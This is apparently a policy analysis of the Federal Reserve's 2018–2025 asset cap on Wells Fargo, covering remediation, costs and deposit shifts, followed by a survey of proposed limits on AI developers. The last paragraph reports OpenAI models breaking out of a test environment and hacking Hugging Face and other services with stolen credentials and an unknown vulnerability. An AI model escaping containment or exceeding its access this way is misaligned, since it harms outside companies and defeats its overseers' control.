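Wells Fargo still had to carry out the plan and have outsiders check the work, which took another three and a half years. During that time other regulators kept finding problems.

Many customers were already waiting for compensation. In March 2020, the House Financial Services Committee heard that the OCC knew of dozens of cases in which the bank had to compensate more than 50,000 customers or accounts, or had caused more than $10 million of harm. In September 2021, the OCC fined the bank $250 million for failing to repair its mortgage servicing, as Warren (2024) noted in a letter to the Federal Reserve.

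In December 2022 the bank reached a $3.7 billion settlement with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that protects customers of financial firms. The bank had mishandled auto loans, mortgages and deposit accounts, harming more than 16 million customers. Rohit Chopra, the CFPB's director, complained that the bank's product launches and growth initiatives had delayed its reforms. The cap limited the bank's balance sheet but did not stop managers from spending their time on new products such as credit cards.

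These penalties make it harder to believe that the cap was steadily repairing the bank, although a penalty may come years after the misconduct. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) acted in 2022 over wire transfers that the bank had failed to report on time in 2019.

The OCC's action of September 2024 is harder to attribute to old problems, because the agency found deficiencies in the bank's current controls against money laundering, including its checks on customers and its reporting of suspicious activity. Warren counted 40 corrective actions in the resulting agreement. According to a news report she cited, the bank sent the Federal Reserve its third-party review in the same month. Wells Fargo was therefore seeking release from the cap while another supervisor was demanding an overhaul of part of its compliance work.

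In February 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) closed two orders against the bank from 2011, on mortgage lending and foreclosures. Seven enforcement actions against Wells Fargo ended in less than five months that year, according to National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order*. On 30 May the Federal Reserve's board voted to lift the cap, about eight months after it received the review. Most of the delay in lifting the cap therefore came before the Federal Reserve received the completed review.

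### What the cap may have contributed

The best argument that the cap helped is that milder measures had already failed. Federal Reserve examiners found basic weaknesses in the bank's risk management in December 2012. They spent the next five years pressing for repairs in private letters, which the House Financial Services Committee's majority staff judged ineffective. In October 2017, for instance, the Federal Reserve gave the bank 60 days to submit a plan for strengthening its risk function, but the bank still had not submitted an acceptable one more than two years later.

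The cap made delay more expensive by holding down earnings for as long as it lasted, and investors could ask about it every quarter. Executives and advisers across the industry told Bloomberg in 2020 that they considered it the harshest measure regulators had, short of forcing a bank out of business. Scharf said he spent more than half his time making sure the bank was building the risk systems regulators wanted.

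The bank also spent more on controls. McGraw Hill's *After the Scandal* (2025), a secondary source, says that the bank spent about $2.5 billion more a year than in 2018 and hired thousands of risk staff. The figure does not show how much of the spending was due to the cap, since other regulators' orders called for many of the same improvements.

Even opponents of lifting the cap credited it with some effect. In a letter published by House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2025), Warren and Representative Maxine Waters called the cap "a valuable tool to focus the firm's leadership" on the underlying problems.

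However, managers can focus on getting a restriction lifted rather than on the problem that led to it. The majority staff found in 2020 that key leaders at Wells Fargo had done this. The first rejected plan fits this finding because the bank met the 60-day deadline with a plan that had too little detail to assess. In its 2019 letter, the Federal Reserve told the bank to take the time it needed and improve its quality control.

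Comparing the bank's plans for different regulators also suggests that the cap had little effect at first. In 2018 Wells Fargo was writing plans for the OCC and the CFPB too, under orders that did not limit its growth. The OCC sent back the bank's plan that July because it lacked substance and detail in several areas. By the end of January 2020, the CFPB had received four versions of a plan for compensating customers and approved none. If the cap was focusing the bank's effort, its plans for the Federal Reserve should have been noticeably better than the others, but they were not. The comparison is rough because all the plans depended on the same managers and weak systems, so any benefit from the cap could have spread to the bank's work for the other agencies.

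### Other explanations for the repair

New leadership is the most plausible alternative explanation. *Uniquely Flawed* (2020), a report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, concluded that the bank was "no closer" to complying with its orders when Sloan left in 2019 than when he took over in 2016. The staff blamed Sloan, a 29-year veteran of the bank, for resisting the advice of risk experts and failing to hold managers accountable. They also blamed the bank's structure, in which the heads of separate businesses had great independence and each business wrote its own risk plan.

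Scharf came from outside the bank and gave each of its five divisions its own chief risk officer. Joseph Otting, the head of the OCC, said in March 2020 that he was encouraged by Scharf's focus on regulatory matters, according to RegReport's *House Financial Services report faults regulators, Wells Fargo for poor response to consumer abuses* (2020). The bank had an acceptable plan 16 months after Scharf arrived. The same cap had applied under Sloan, so the cap alone cannot explain why the bank produced an acceptable plan under Scharf but not under Sloan.

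The cap may have helped to bring about the change of leadership, though. In October 2018 Warren urged the Federal Reserve to keep the cap until the bank replaced Sloan (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2018). If the directors gave in to such pressure, the cap worked by changing the leadership, and the two explanations are compatible. But the board awarded Sloan a $2 million bonus for 2018, the first year of the cap, so the cap does not seem to have turned the directors against him. He left after a hostile hearing and a public rebuke from the OCC, saying that the attention on him had become a distraction. Karen Peetz, who chaired the board's risk committee until she resigned in January 2019, told the House committee's staff that the board should have removed him sooner.

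Other regulators were also pressing the bank. In April 2018, two months after the cap began, the OCC and the CFPB fined it $1 billion and ordered it to improve its management of compliance risk. The OCC wrote in March 2019 that the "vast majority of progress" seemed to follow repeated pressure from regulators. That is evidence that the bank responded to regulatory pressure, but it does not show what effect the cap had on its own.

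The bank also faced possible prosecution. In February 2020 it agreed to pay $3 billion to the Justice Department and the SEC over the sham accounts. The Justice Department agreed not to bring criminal charges if the bank cooperated with investigations and obeyed the relevant laws for three years. During that time the bank completed the successful plan and spent its first two years carrying it out. In January 2020 the OCC had charged five former executives, and John Stumpf, the former chief executive, had accepted a ban from banking and a $17.5 million penalty. The managers who replaced them therefore had personal reasons to take compliance seriously.

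The Federal Reserve may have lifted the cap because supervisory policy changed, rather than because the bank was repaired. National Mortgage News reports that all 12 enforcement actions against the bank from the 2010s have ended, most of them after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. The OCC also settled its last three cases against former Wells Fargo executives for $150,000 in total, after seeking $18.5 million. However, the Federal Reserve received the third-party review before the 2024 election. RegReport's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* reports that the vote to lift the cap was unanimous, and the governors who voted included Michael Barr, who had led the Federal Reserve's supervision until February 2025. The new political climate may have affected the timing, but it is unlikely to fully explain the decision.

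### Why one case cannot settle the question

Suppose the bank needed T₁ years to earn its release with the cap and would have needed T₀ years without it. The time that the cap saved is

T₀ − T₁.

Wells Fargo's repair took about 7.3 years under the asset cap, and nobody can observe how long it would have taken without the cap. If it would have taken nine years, the cap saved 1.7 years. If it would have taken six, the cap slowed the repair, perhaps by encouraging hasty plans.

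Estimating T₀ would require a similar bank with similar failures and the same pressures apart from the cap. None of the other giant American banks had failed in the same way. American Banker notes that a Federal Reserve order against JPMorgan Chase over the "London Whale" trading losses lasted from 2013 to 2019, so repairs at large banks can take years even without a scandal on the scale of Wells Fargo's. But a failure to control traders is too different from abuse across several consumer businesses for the JPMorgan case to be used to estimate T₀.

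More cases would help only if researchers could correct for how regulators choose which banks to cap. Regulators are likely to cap only the worst-run banks, which would take longest to repair with or without a cap. Capped banks would then look slow to improve even if caps worked well.

The timing within the Wells Fargo case does not separate the explanations either, because the pressures on the bank overlapped.

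| Period | Asset cap | 2016 orders on sales practices | Chief executive from outside | Agreement with prosecutors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 to January 2018 | No | From September 2016 | No | No | Basic weaknesses remained |
| February 2018 to March 2019 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Federal Reserve rejected two sets of plans |
| October 2019 to February 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | From February 2020 | Federal Reserve accepted the plan |

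In the first year of the cap, the bank did not produce an acceptable plan, even though it was also under orders from other regulators. It succeeded later, when it had both the cap and a chief executive from outside, Scharf. The bank never attempted the repairs under an outside chief executive without the cap, so it is unclear whether Scharf would have done as well without it.

The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than premise 2. The cap probably kept the repairs at the top of the bank's agenda and made delay costly. But it could not provide managers who knew how to make the repairs, and the bank lost nearly two years before it hired a chief executive who did.

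### The dispute over the release

The Federal Reserve based its decision to remove the cap on the terms of the order that had imposed it. It said that it had examined the bank's repairs and the third-party assessments, and had also assessed governance and risk management across the firm itself. The two-page *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order Issued Upon Consent* cites "numerous supervisory activities" and finds that the bank had met the conditions, but it does not describe the evidence.

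Barr (2025), in *Statement on Wells Fargo Asset Cap Termination by Governor Michael S. Barr*, called the removal of the cap "successful remediation to the required standard". He credited focused management, strong board oversight and strict supervision, and said all three had to continue. His account could fit several explanations of the repair, because strict supervision included years of examinations and rejected plans as well as the cap.

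Warren and Waters wrote to the Federal Reserve the day after the announcement and asked it to reverse the decision. They described the vote as a rubber stamp and the order as vague. They wanted the cap kept or lowered until Wells Fargo had a clean record. They cited three actions against the bank in the previous nine months: the OCC's finding on money laundering, a CFPB lawsuit over fraud on the payment service Zelle, and a $35 million SEC penalty over the handling of clients' cash.

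The lawsuit and the SEC penalty are weaker evidence of problems specific to Wells Fargo than the letter suggests. The CFPB also sued JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America over Zelle, and the SEC also charged Merrill Lynch over its handling of clients' cash. None of those firms was under a cap. The OCC's finding is more troubling, because it concerned Wells Fargo alone and the 2018 order was partly about compliance. The Federal Reserve did not mention that finding in the release order.

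Warren and Waters also cited an April 2025 report by the Committee for Better Banks, a workers' group set up by the Communications Workers of America, a trade union. In the group's survey, 84% of branch workers said they worried about pressure from sales goals. Some employees alleged that managers encouraged staff to downgrade misconduct complaints so that the bank would not investigate them fully. The group has an interest in the dispute, and worry about sales goals does not prove that there were new sham accounts. But sales pressure led to the original scandal, so the allegations deserved an answer.

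The disagreement was partly about what counted as repair. The order's conditions for lifting the cap did not require the bank to go for any period without breaking the law. Under those conditions, the Federal Reserve had good grounds to lift the cap if its private findings were sound. Warren and Waters were in effect asking for a stricter condition than the bank had accepted in 2018.

The bank's record since the release is too short to show who was right. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve ended the rest of the order after finding that the improvements had made the bank's risk management effective. According to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026), no public consent orders against the bank remained. The OCC's 2024 agreement on money laundering, a different kind of enforcement action, was still open. Nine months without a new scandal would be weak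 evidence of repair, because employees began opening unauthorised accounts as early as 2002 and the public did not learn of it until 2013.

### The complaint of secrecy

The Federal Reserve does not appear to have published any part of either review behind the release, which makes the release harder for outsiders to judge. In March 2018 Jerome Powell, the Federal Reserve's chair, told Warren that he could not commit to publishing the first review but would consider it, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Sen. Warren, Fed Chair Powell Tangle Over Wells Fargo Sanction* (2018). In May he promised to decide how much the Federal Reserve could disclose once the review was ready, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *After Push from Senator Warren, Federal Reserve Will Require Public Board Vote* (2018). He also agreed that the board would vote on lifting the cap instead of leaving the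 decision to staff, which made the governors answerable for it.

Both critics and defenders of the bank made the complaint. David Zaring, who had criticised the Federal Reserve's lack of openness, pointed out that what counts as good risk management is partly subjective. He argued that a regulator could accuse almost any bank of poor risk management, which made the cap a dangerous precedent. Greg Baer, who headed the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, called on the Federal Reserve to explain where Wells Fargo stood or remove the cap. He asked how stopping the bank from opening branches or underwriting municipal bonds made it safer.

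The argument for confidentiality is that examiners need access to a bank's private information, and banks may be less candid if they expect it to be published. Powell told Warren that reviews of this kind consist mostly of confidential information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo will need a formal vote from the Federal Reserve* (2018). Karen Petrou, a banking consultant, made the narrower point that a regulator acting against many banks can publish general lessons without exposing any one of them, but only Wells Fargo was under this cap.

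Secrecy did harm here because it left managers to describe their own progress. When Sloan spoke of detailed feedback in May 2018, investors could not know that the Federal Reserve had just found the plans too incomplete to assess. Republican staff later called his public statements about the orders incomplete and overly optimistic. The letters that corrected his account became public only because Congress investigated. Warren and Waters cited that investigation in 2025 when they asked for five years of examination reports. A regulator could disclose the date of each submission and whether the submission was accepted, while keeping customer records and commercial details private. With that information, investors would have known by the summer of 2018 that the bank was far from having the cap lifted.

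### Whether to break up a bank that stays unrepaired

By 2023 some critics had concluded that the cap was too weak. Dennis Kelleher, head of the advocacy group Better Markets, said regulators should start considering whether to break up the bank, since five years had passed without a repair. Waters had called the bank too big to manage as early as 2016, and in their 2025 letter she and Warren again asked for it to be broken up.

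Their argument exposes a weakness in any cap set at a firm's current size. If Wells Fargo's managers could not control a bank with $1.95 trillion in assets, holding it at that size left it too big for them to control. A cap also takes the regulator little effort to maintain. Todd Phillips, a former lawyer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, told American Banker that the Federal Reserve would probably be content to leave it in place indefinitely. The regulator may then have little reason to help finish the repair or move to a stronger measure, while customers remain exposed to harm.

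Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee rejected the claim that Wells Fargo's size was the problem. Other large banks had built central systems for managing risk after the 2008 financial crisis, while Wells Fargo had kept its businesses separate. The bank's chief risk officer, who had joined from JPMorgan Chase in 2018, told the committee that size mattered less than the ability to find and fix problems.

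If the Federal Reserve's findings are sound, later events favour the Republicans' view, since the bank met the conditions without being broken up. But it also became simpler under the cap, selling its $10 billion student loan portfolio, its asset management division and its corporate trust business. Scharf said the cap was not the reason for these sales, though he welcomed the room they made under it. When the cap ended, he listed the simpler mix of businesses among the changes that had made the bank stronger, according to Banking Dive. Running fewer businesses may therefore have made the repair easier.

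## What the restriction cost and who bore the cost

For seven years, Wells Fargo's shareholders missed out on profit from the growth that the cap prevented, and some of its customers had to take their business elsewhere. Premise 3 requires that these costs were acceptable, which depends on how large they were and who bore them. Other banks gained much of the business that Wells Fargo lost, which added a risk because some of the deposits moved to smaller banks that were more vulnerable to a run.

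### The profit that shareholders lost

The bank's forecast covered only 2018. Sloan said the cap would reduce that year's profits by at most $400 million, and he thought at the time that the bank might satisfy the Federal Reserve by September. His figure is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a cap that lasted until 2025.

By August 2020, Bloomberg put the lost profit at roughly $4 billion. Its story, which InvestmentNews republished, estimated how much more Wells Fargo would have earned if its assets had grown as fast as its competitors' and had been as profitable. The calculation has two steps:

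missing assets = assets at the start × competitors' growth rate

lost profit per year = missing assets × profit per dollar of assets

The following illustration applies this method to the whole period up to early 2025 and is not Bloomberg's own calculation. The slowest-growing of the large banks in *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* expanded by 18.5%. Had Wells Fargo grown as much, it would have added about $361 billion to its $1.95 trillion of assets. If each dollar of assets earned one cent a year, a round figure for a large bank, the lost profit would be about $3.6 billion a year.

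The bank would not have lost that much in every year, because the gap between it and its competitors opened gradually. Suppose the missing assets increase by s dollars each year and each dollar earns a return of r. The total profit lost after T years is then

½ × r × s × T².

With r at 1%, s at about $50 billion and T at 7.25 years, the total is about $13 billion. Since T is squared, a cap that lasts twice as long costs four times as much. Arthur Wilmarth, a law professor at George Washington University, made a similar point to Bloomberg, saying that a one-year cap would have been "somewhat painful but not draconian", but that after two and a half years the cap was beginning to look very draconian.

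The result depends heavily on which competitor's growth is used to estimate how Wells Fargo would have grown without the cap. Bank of America, for example, added about $1 trillion in assets after the start of 2018 (McNamee, *Wells Fargo shares rise as US Fed lifts growth cap*). The table repeats the illustration for three growth assumptions, with the return still at 1%.

| Assumed growth of Wells Fargo | Missing assets by early 2025 | Profit lost per year by then | Total profit lost |
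|---|---|---|---|
| 18.5%, like the slowest-growing competitor | $361 billion | $3.6 billion | $13 billion |
| $1 trillion, like Bank of America | $1 trillion | $10 billion | $36 billion |
| 141.8%, like the fastest-growing competitor | $2.77 trillion | $28 billion | $100 billion |

The first two rows are both defensible, yet one total is nearly three times the other. The last row is not a serious estimate, since a bank already among the country's largest would almost certainly not have more than doubled in size.

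Even a well-chosen competitor may be a poor guide to how Wells Fargo would have grown without the cap, because the bank had just been through a scandal and might have grown slowly anyway. Bloomberg acknowledged this, and also that the bank might have earned less on additional assets than on those it already had. The second possibility is quite likely, because a bank that must limit its size will usually give up its least profitable business first. If the missing assets would have earned half a cent per dollar instead of one cent, every profit figure in the table would halve.

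Growth also requires capital, which Bloomberg's method, as described, leaves out. If shareholders fund 8% of a bank's assets, adding $361 billion of assets takes about $29 billion of their money. A bank that cannot grow can return that money to them instead. If they earn 10% on it elsewhere, they receive $2.9 billion a year, which offsets most of the $3.6 billion in lost profit. The 8% and 10% are assumptions, but the calculation shows that the shareholders' loss may have been much smaller than the bank's lost profit.

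On the other hand, Bloomberg's figure left out any lasting damage from customers who switched to a competitor and stayed. It also left out the billions the bank was spending on its overhaul, though most of that spending is better counted as a cost of the repair than of the cap.

The fall in Wells Fargo's share price gives a much larger estimate of the cap's cost, but a worse one. The bank lost more than $200 billion in market value between the start of the cap and August 2020. Much of that loss came in 2020, when the pandemic and falling interest rates hurt banks generally. Its shares did worse than those of its peers, but investors also had the bank's other penalties, its change of chief executive and its rejected plans to worry about.

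Bloomberg compared the cap with the largest financial settlements of the previous decade, such as the $9 billion that the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay in 2014 for violating US sanctions and Bank of America's $17 billion settlement over mortgages. Several authorities shared each of those payments. A single regulator imposed the Wells Fargo cap, which eventually cost more than both settlements combined, on the table's middle assumption. However, settlement money goes to governments or to the people the bank harmed, and neither received any of the profit that Wells Fargo failed to earn. Competitors probably earned some of it.

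### How the bank made room under the cap

Wells Fargo reduced its losses by choosing which deposits to keep. It started in early 2018 by pushing out deposits from other financial institutions. Siddharth Vij told the Charlotte Observer (in the article carried by InsuranceNewsNet) that the bank prioritized deposits from households and small retail customers and gave up larger corporate and commercial ones. Households usually accept lower interest than corporate treasurers do, and they may also take out a credit card or a mortgage.

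By April 2020 the bank had also cut its excess cash and expanded its reverse repo business, according to *How the Fed’s asset cap changed Wells Fargo*. In a reverse repo, a bank buys securities from someone who agrees to buy them back at a slightly higher price, usually within days. This is in effect a short loan with the securities as collateral. A dollar in a reverse repo counts as much toward the cap as a dollar of cash, but it can earn more and it helps the bank serve trading clients.

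Since the cap treated all assets alike, it gave the bank a reason to replace safe assets with riskier, better-paying ones. Regulators weight each type of asset by its risk, for example zero for US government bonds and 100% for many corporate loans. The weighted total divided by total assets is the bank's risk density. *Constrained by Fed cap, RWA density rises at Wells Fargo* reported that the bank's risk density rose from 64.6% to 65.8% during 2018, while other large American banks did not become riskier. But the weighted total fell slightly, to $1.25 trillion, because the bank had shrunk. The rise in density did not become a long-term trend, since over the full seven years Wells Fargo's risk density lagged behind that of its peers.

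Wells Fargo could also make room under the cap by selling loans soon after making them. A bank that does this keeps any fee and any gain on the sale, but gives up years of interest. Christopher Marinac, research director at the investment bank Janney Montgomery Scott, expected Wells Fargo to keep more of its commercial and home equity loans once the cap was lifted, instead of "having to sell into secondary markets". Selling whole businesses, such as student lending, also freed room.

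Wells Fargo also expanded in businesses that earn a lot relative to their assets. Its corporate and investment banking revenue rose 40%, from $13.84 billion in 2019 to $19.34 billion in 2024, according to IFR, a trade publication on capital markets. This revenue grew even though the cap held the bank's total assets almost flat, so an estimate that assumes profits can grow only as fast as assets will overstate the loss. Marinac thought that the cap had forced the bank to be creative in how it made money, and that this would serve it well later.

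### When the cap was tight and when it was slack

The cap held the bank back more in some years than in others. It was set at the bank's total assets at the end of 2017. A year later, Wells Fargo had $1.89 trillion in assets, about $56 billion below the cap. Part of that gap was probably a safety margin, because a bank cannot fully control how much its customers deposit or draw from their existing credit lines.

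The pandemic used up that kind of margin. In 2020, companies wanted both to borrow and to build up cash, and Wells Fargo struggled to meet the demand for loans and turned away some deposits. Interest rates were also falling, which reduces what a bank earns on each loan. A bank can normally make up for some of this by lending more, but Scharf told analysts in July that the cap had limited Wells Fargo's ability to do so.

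Wells Fargo's net interest income, which is what a bank earns on loans and securities minus what it pays on deposits and other borrowing, fell by 18% in the second quarter of 2020. The bank's finance chief, John Shrewsberry, estimated that the fall might have been half as large if the bank had been able to expand. He had an interest in blaming the cap rather than the bank's own decisions, so his estimate is better treated as an upper limit on the cap's effect.

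By late 2023 the pressure had eased, and Scharf told a Goldman Sachs conference that the cap was hardly limiting the bank, Bloomberg reported. But in May 2024 he said the cap was limiting the bank's ability to take in more corporate deposits and expand its trading business, according to The Wealth Advisor's *Wells Fargo's regulatory burden eases further, CFPB terminates 2022 punishment*.

These swings weaken the estimates of lost profit, which assume the bank would have grown along with its competitors throughout. If loan demand was weak in 2023, Wells Fargo might not have grown much that year even without the cap. In 2020 the cap cost more than a formula based on steady growth suggests, because it stopped the bank from growing when customers most wanted it to.

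Wells Fargo's growth after June 2025 suggests that the cap was holding it back by the end. Its assets rose by $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025, passing $2 trillion for the first time, according to *Wells Fargo assets surpass $2trn as cap lift fuels expansion*. *Wells Fargo posts fastest assets growth among US G-Sibs* reported a further rise of $85.7 billion in the fourth quarter. The bank therefore added about $168 billion in six months, whereas the first illustration above assumes an uncapped bank would have added about $50 billion a year. But securities and trading assets accounted for much of the third-quarter growth. A bank can buy securities in days but may need years to win back a company that moved its accounts elsewhere, so this early growth does not show that Wells Fargo has recovered the business it lost.

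### The customers who had to go elsewhere

Households were among the main victims of the sham accounts, and Wells Fargo tried hardest to keep their deposits. It instead turned away companies and financial institutions, most of which could use other banks. Moving a large deposit normally means some administrative work for a company and perhaps a little lost interest. Being turned away mattered more in the spring of 2020, when many companies needed credit at once and other banks were busy with their own customers. Small firms seeking pandemic loans had even fewer options, which is why the Federal Reserve granted its exemption.

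The estimates of lost profit exclude both these customers' losses and the benefit to people whom a larger Wells Fargo might have harmed. The bank was still mishandling mortgages and auto loans in the early years of the cap, so with more borrowers it could have mistreated more people. This benefit is hard to measure, but judging premise 3 requires considering it alongside the losses.

### The deposits that rivals gained

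JPMorgan Chase added nearly $2 trillion in assets between the start of 2018 and the end of the cap, twice as much as Bank of America did. Wells Fargo slipped from third to fourth among American banks by assets. McNamee, citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that regional banks together added around $1 trillion to their average yearly deposits between 2019 and 2024. If Wells Fargo's deposits had grown at the national rate over the same period, the bank might have had $400 billion more.

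The cap therefore explains only part of the regional banks' growth. Even if they had received all $400 billion, which is unlikely given how much the giant banks grew, that money would account for 40% of their gain.

The most direct research on the question is *Size-Based Regulation and Bank Fragility*, a paper by Vij and Tianyue Ruan, a finance professor at the National University of Singapore. It estimates that the cap cost Wells Fargo 2.2% of aggregate bank deposits. American banks held roughly $18 trillion in deposits in 2024, so that share was about $400 billion. This is close to the Journal's figure, though the two may not cover the same years or define deposits in the same way.

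The Wells Fargo cap is unusually useful for this kind of research. Most rules for large banks apply to many banks at once, and the banks adjust before the rules take effect. The Federal Reserve capped only Wells Fargo, on a date outsiders did not know beforehand, for reasons unrelated to the condition of the bank's competitors. If banks that compete closely with Wells Fargo then gain more deposits than similar banks that do not, the cap is a plausible cause. Comparing Wells Fargo's deposits with national growth does less to rule out other causes.

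According to Vij, the bank kept household deposits and gave up corporate ones. That looks much more like a bank managing its size than customers leaving because of the scandal, which is the main alternative explanation. The scandal mostly concerned households, so a loss of trust should have driven them away first. Vij also said that many of the deposits went to regional banks.

### The risk that moved to smaller banks

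It matters where these deposits went because large corporate deposits are more likely to run. The FDIC insures only $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so if a company moves $10 million from Wells Fargo to a regional bank, $9.75 million is uninsured at either bank. That gives the company good reason to withdraw its money at the first sign of trouble. The regional bank is also more likely than Wells Fargo to depend heavily on a few such customers, and investors have less reason to expect the government to rescue it.

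The danger became clear in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed after a run by its depositors and investors began to sell shares in other regional banks. In *Contagion Effects of the Silicon Valley Bank Run*, Choi, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Yorulmazer (2023) found that uninsured deposits, unrealised losses on securities that banks planned to hold to maturity, bank size and cash holdings all had significant effects on the fall in bank shares. The first two make each other worse. When interest rates rise, older bonds lose value, but a bank can avoid taking the loss as long as it does not have to sell them. If uninsured depositors leave, it may have to sell the bonds and take the loss.

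Ruan and Vij found that stricter regulation of large banks after the 2008 financial crisis contributed to the fragility of smaller banks that the 2023 crisis revealed, according to Ruan's web page *Research Areas*. Their evidence for this broader claim is the Wells Fargo cap. When a regulator limits a large bank, some of its deposits move to smaller banks, including deposits that customers are quick to withdraw at signs of trouble.

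The cap at most contributed to the crisis. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors were largely technology companies and their investors, and its losses came from long-term bonds it bought before interest rates rose. Bank deposits would also have grown enormously during the pandemic without the cap. But even a modest contribution would be a cost that Sloan's forecast and Bloomberg's estimate both omit, because it would have fallen on other banks, their depositors and the insurance fund.

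The shareholders' losses are the easiest of these costs to defend. They owned the bank and elected the directors whose oversight had failed, and the threat of lower profits was meant to make both groups demand repairs. Many shareholders had probably bought their shares without knowing of the misconduct, but the same is true when a regulator fines a company. Depositors at a regional bank in another state had no say in how Wells Fargo ran its branches and no way to make it improve. The Federal Reserve could have kept the cap and still reduced the risk to them, for instance by more closely watching the smaller banks that were taking in large uninsured deposits. A regulator that capped one AI developer would face a similar problem if customers and researchers moved to a less careful competitor.

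## Limits on AI developers that have been proposed, adopted or tried

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of its training, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and leaders of both companies asked for limits on the whole industry. None of these measures is an asset cap. They differ in who sets the limit, whom it binds and what has to happen before it ends.

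Limits on AI developers can be divided into four kinds. A regulator can impose a ceiling on one developer because of its failures, which is the direct counterpart of the Wells Fargo cap. A government or group of governments can impose the same ceiling on the whole industry. A developer can pause its own training. Either a government or the developer can block a model's public release, which leaves the developer free to train the next one.

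### A ceiling on one developer

No regulator appears to have capped a single AI developer's compute or capability until the developer fixed its safety failures, so the best current example is a proposal. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on what AI legislation should contain. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) reports that he suggested "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improved to match.

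A law like this would cover every developer but apply to each one separately. If two developers reached the same threshold and only one had adequate safeguards, the other would have to wait until it fixed its own. In this respect, the law would resemble the Wells Fargo order. But the Federal Reserve acted because of years of abuse, and it set the cap at the bank's existing size. Under Amodei's rule, any developer could keep growing until it reached the threshold, whatever its record, and even one with a clean record might then have to stop.

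A regulator could also ration compute. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre, describes controls on AI chips that would let a regulator license a set amount of training or inference (running a finished model). A developer that used up its allowance would need new permission, and if allowances were small it would be applying almost continuously. The regulator could let a developer grow in steps as its repairs advanced, which the Wells Fargo order did not provide for. But if the regulator took no decision, the developer would run out of compute and have to stop. That default is harsher than the one Wells Fargo faced, because the bank could carry on at the same size when the Federal Reserve took no decision.

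Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a power to stop large training runs, which would also work as a cap on a single developer if the supervisor lifted the restriction once the developer had fixed its problems. Other proposals go straight to harsher measures. Under *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, national regulators could shut down training runs or whole projects and permanently revoke a developer's licence. Those powers are closer to closing a bank than to capping its growth. A regulator with no milder option may hesitate to use them on a company with millions of customers.

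### Ceilings on the whole industry

Draft treaties are the clearest examples of an industry-wide ceiling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The treaty would therefore forbid developers to repeat runs that some of them had already completed, whereas the asset cap let Wells Fargo stay as large as it was.

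Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would remain legal but would be monitored. Sixteen H100s, a common type of AI chip, would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, so the monitoring would cover even quite small projects. The treaty's technical body would learn from the monitoring how AI development was changing and could adjust the thresholds.

The draft also sets a limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, which is further training of an existing model. MIRI's team included this limit because anyone can already download many capable models. Nobody can recall those copies, but a treaty might stop people from making large improvements to them. The draft would also restrict research that raises algorithmic efficiency.

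Other proposals set the ceiling much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, compares eight proposals and finds that four state compute thresholds. The four are the MIRI draft, *A Narrow Path*, Aguirre's proposal and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The last describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would work by restricting access to computing infrastructure or building limits into the hardware.

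| Proposal | Bans training runs above | Licenses or monitors runs above | Bans processing speeds above |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | No figure |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |

The strictest ban is 1,000 times lower than the most lenient. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre ban the same total amount of training, but they would allow developers to reach it at different speeds. Computers running at the highest speed that *A Narrow Path* permits would take

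10²⁷ ÷ 10¹⁹ = 10⁸ seconds,

or a little over three years, to complete the largest permitted run. Under Aguirre's limits the same run would take 10⁷ seconds, about 116 days. Developers rarely want to spend three years on one run, so in *A Narrow Path* the limit on speed would usually matter more than the limit on the total.

An industry-wide ceiling avoids the problem in premise 7, because the same limit binds every developer, so none can race ahead of the others. However, a developer that fixed its safety failures would stay under the ceiling until governments raised it for everyone, so the ceiling would give that developer little extra reason to fix them. A treaty of this kind could limit danger, but it would put far less pressure on a badly run firm to fix its failures than the asset cap put on Wells Fargo.

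Some proposals limit what developers do with their models instead of how much compute they use. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies should be free to use a model for AI research only some time after it finishes training, perhaps nine months. This would slow the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic has announced a much milder version for itself. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on improving future ones (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

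Later on the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. These limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman also want shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI first paused its training after its models attacked another company. In July 2026, the models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four other services that OpenAI did not name (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said its AI got in using stolen credentials and a previously unknown weakness in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026).

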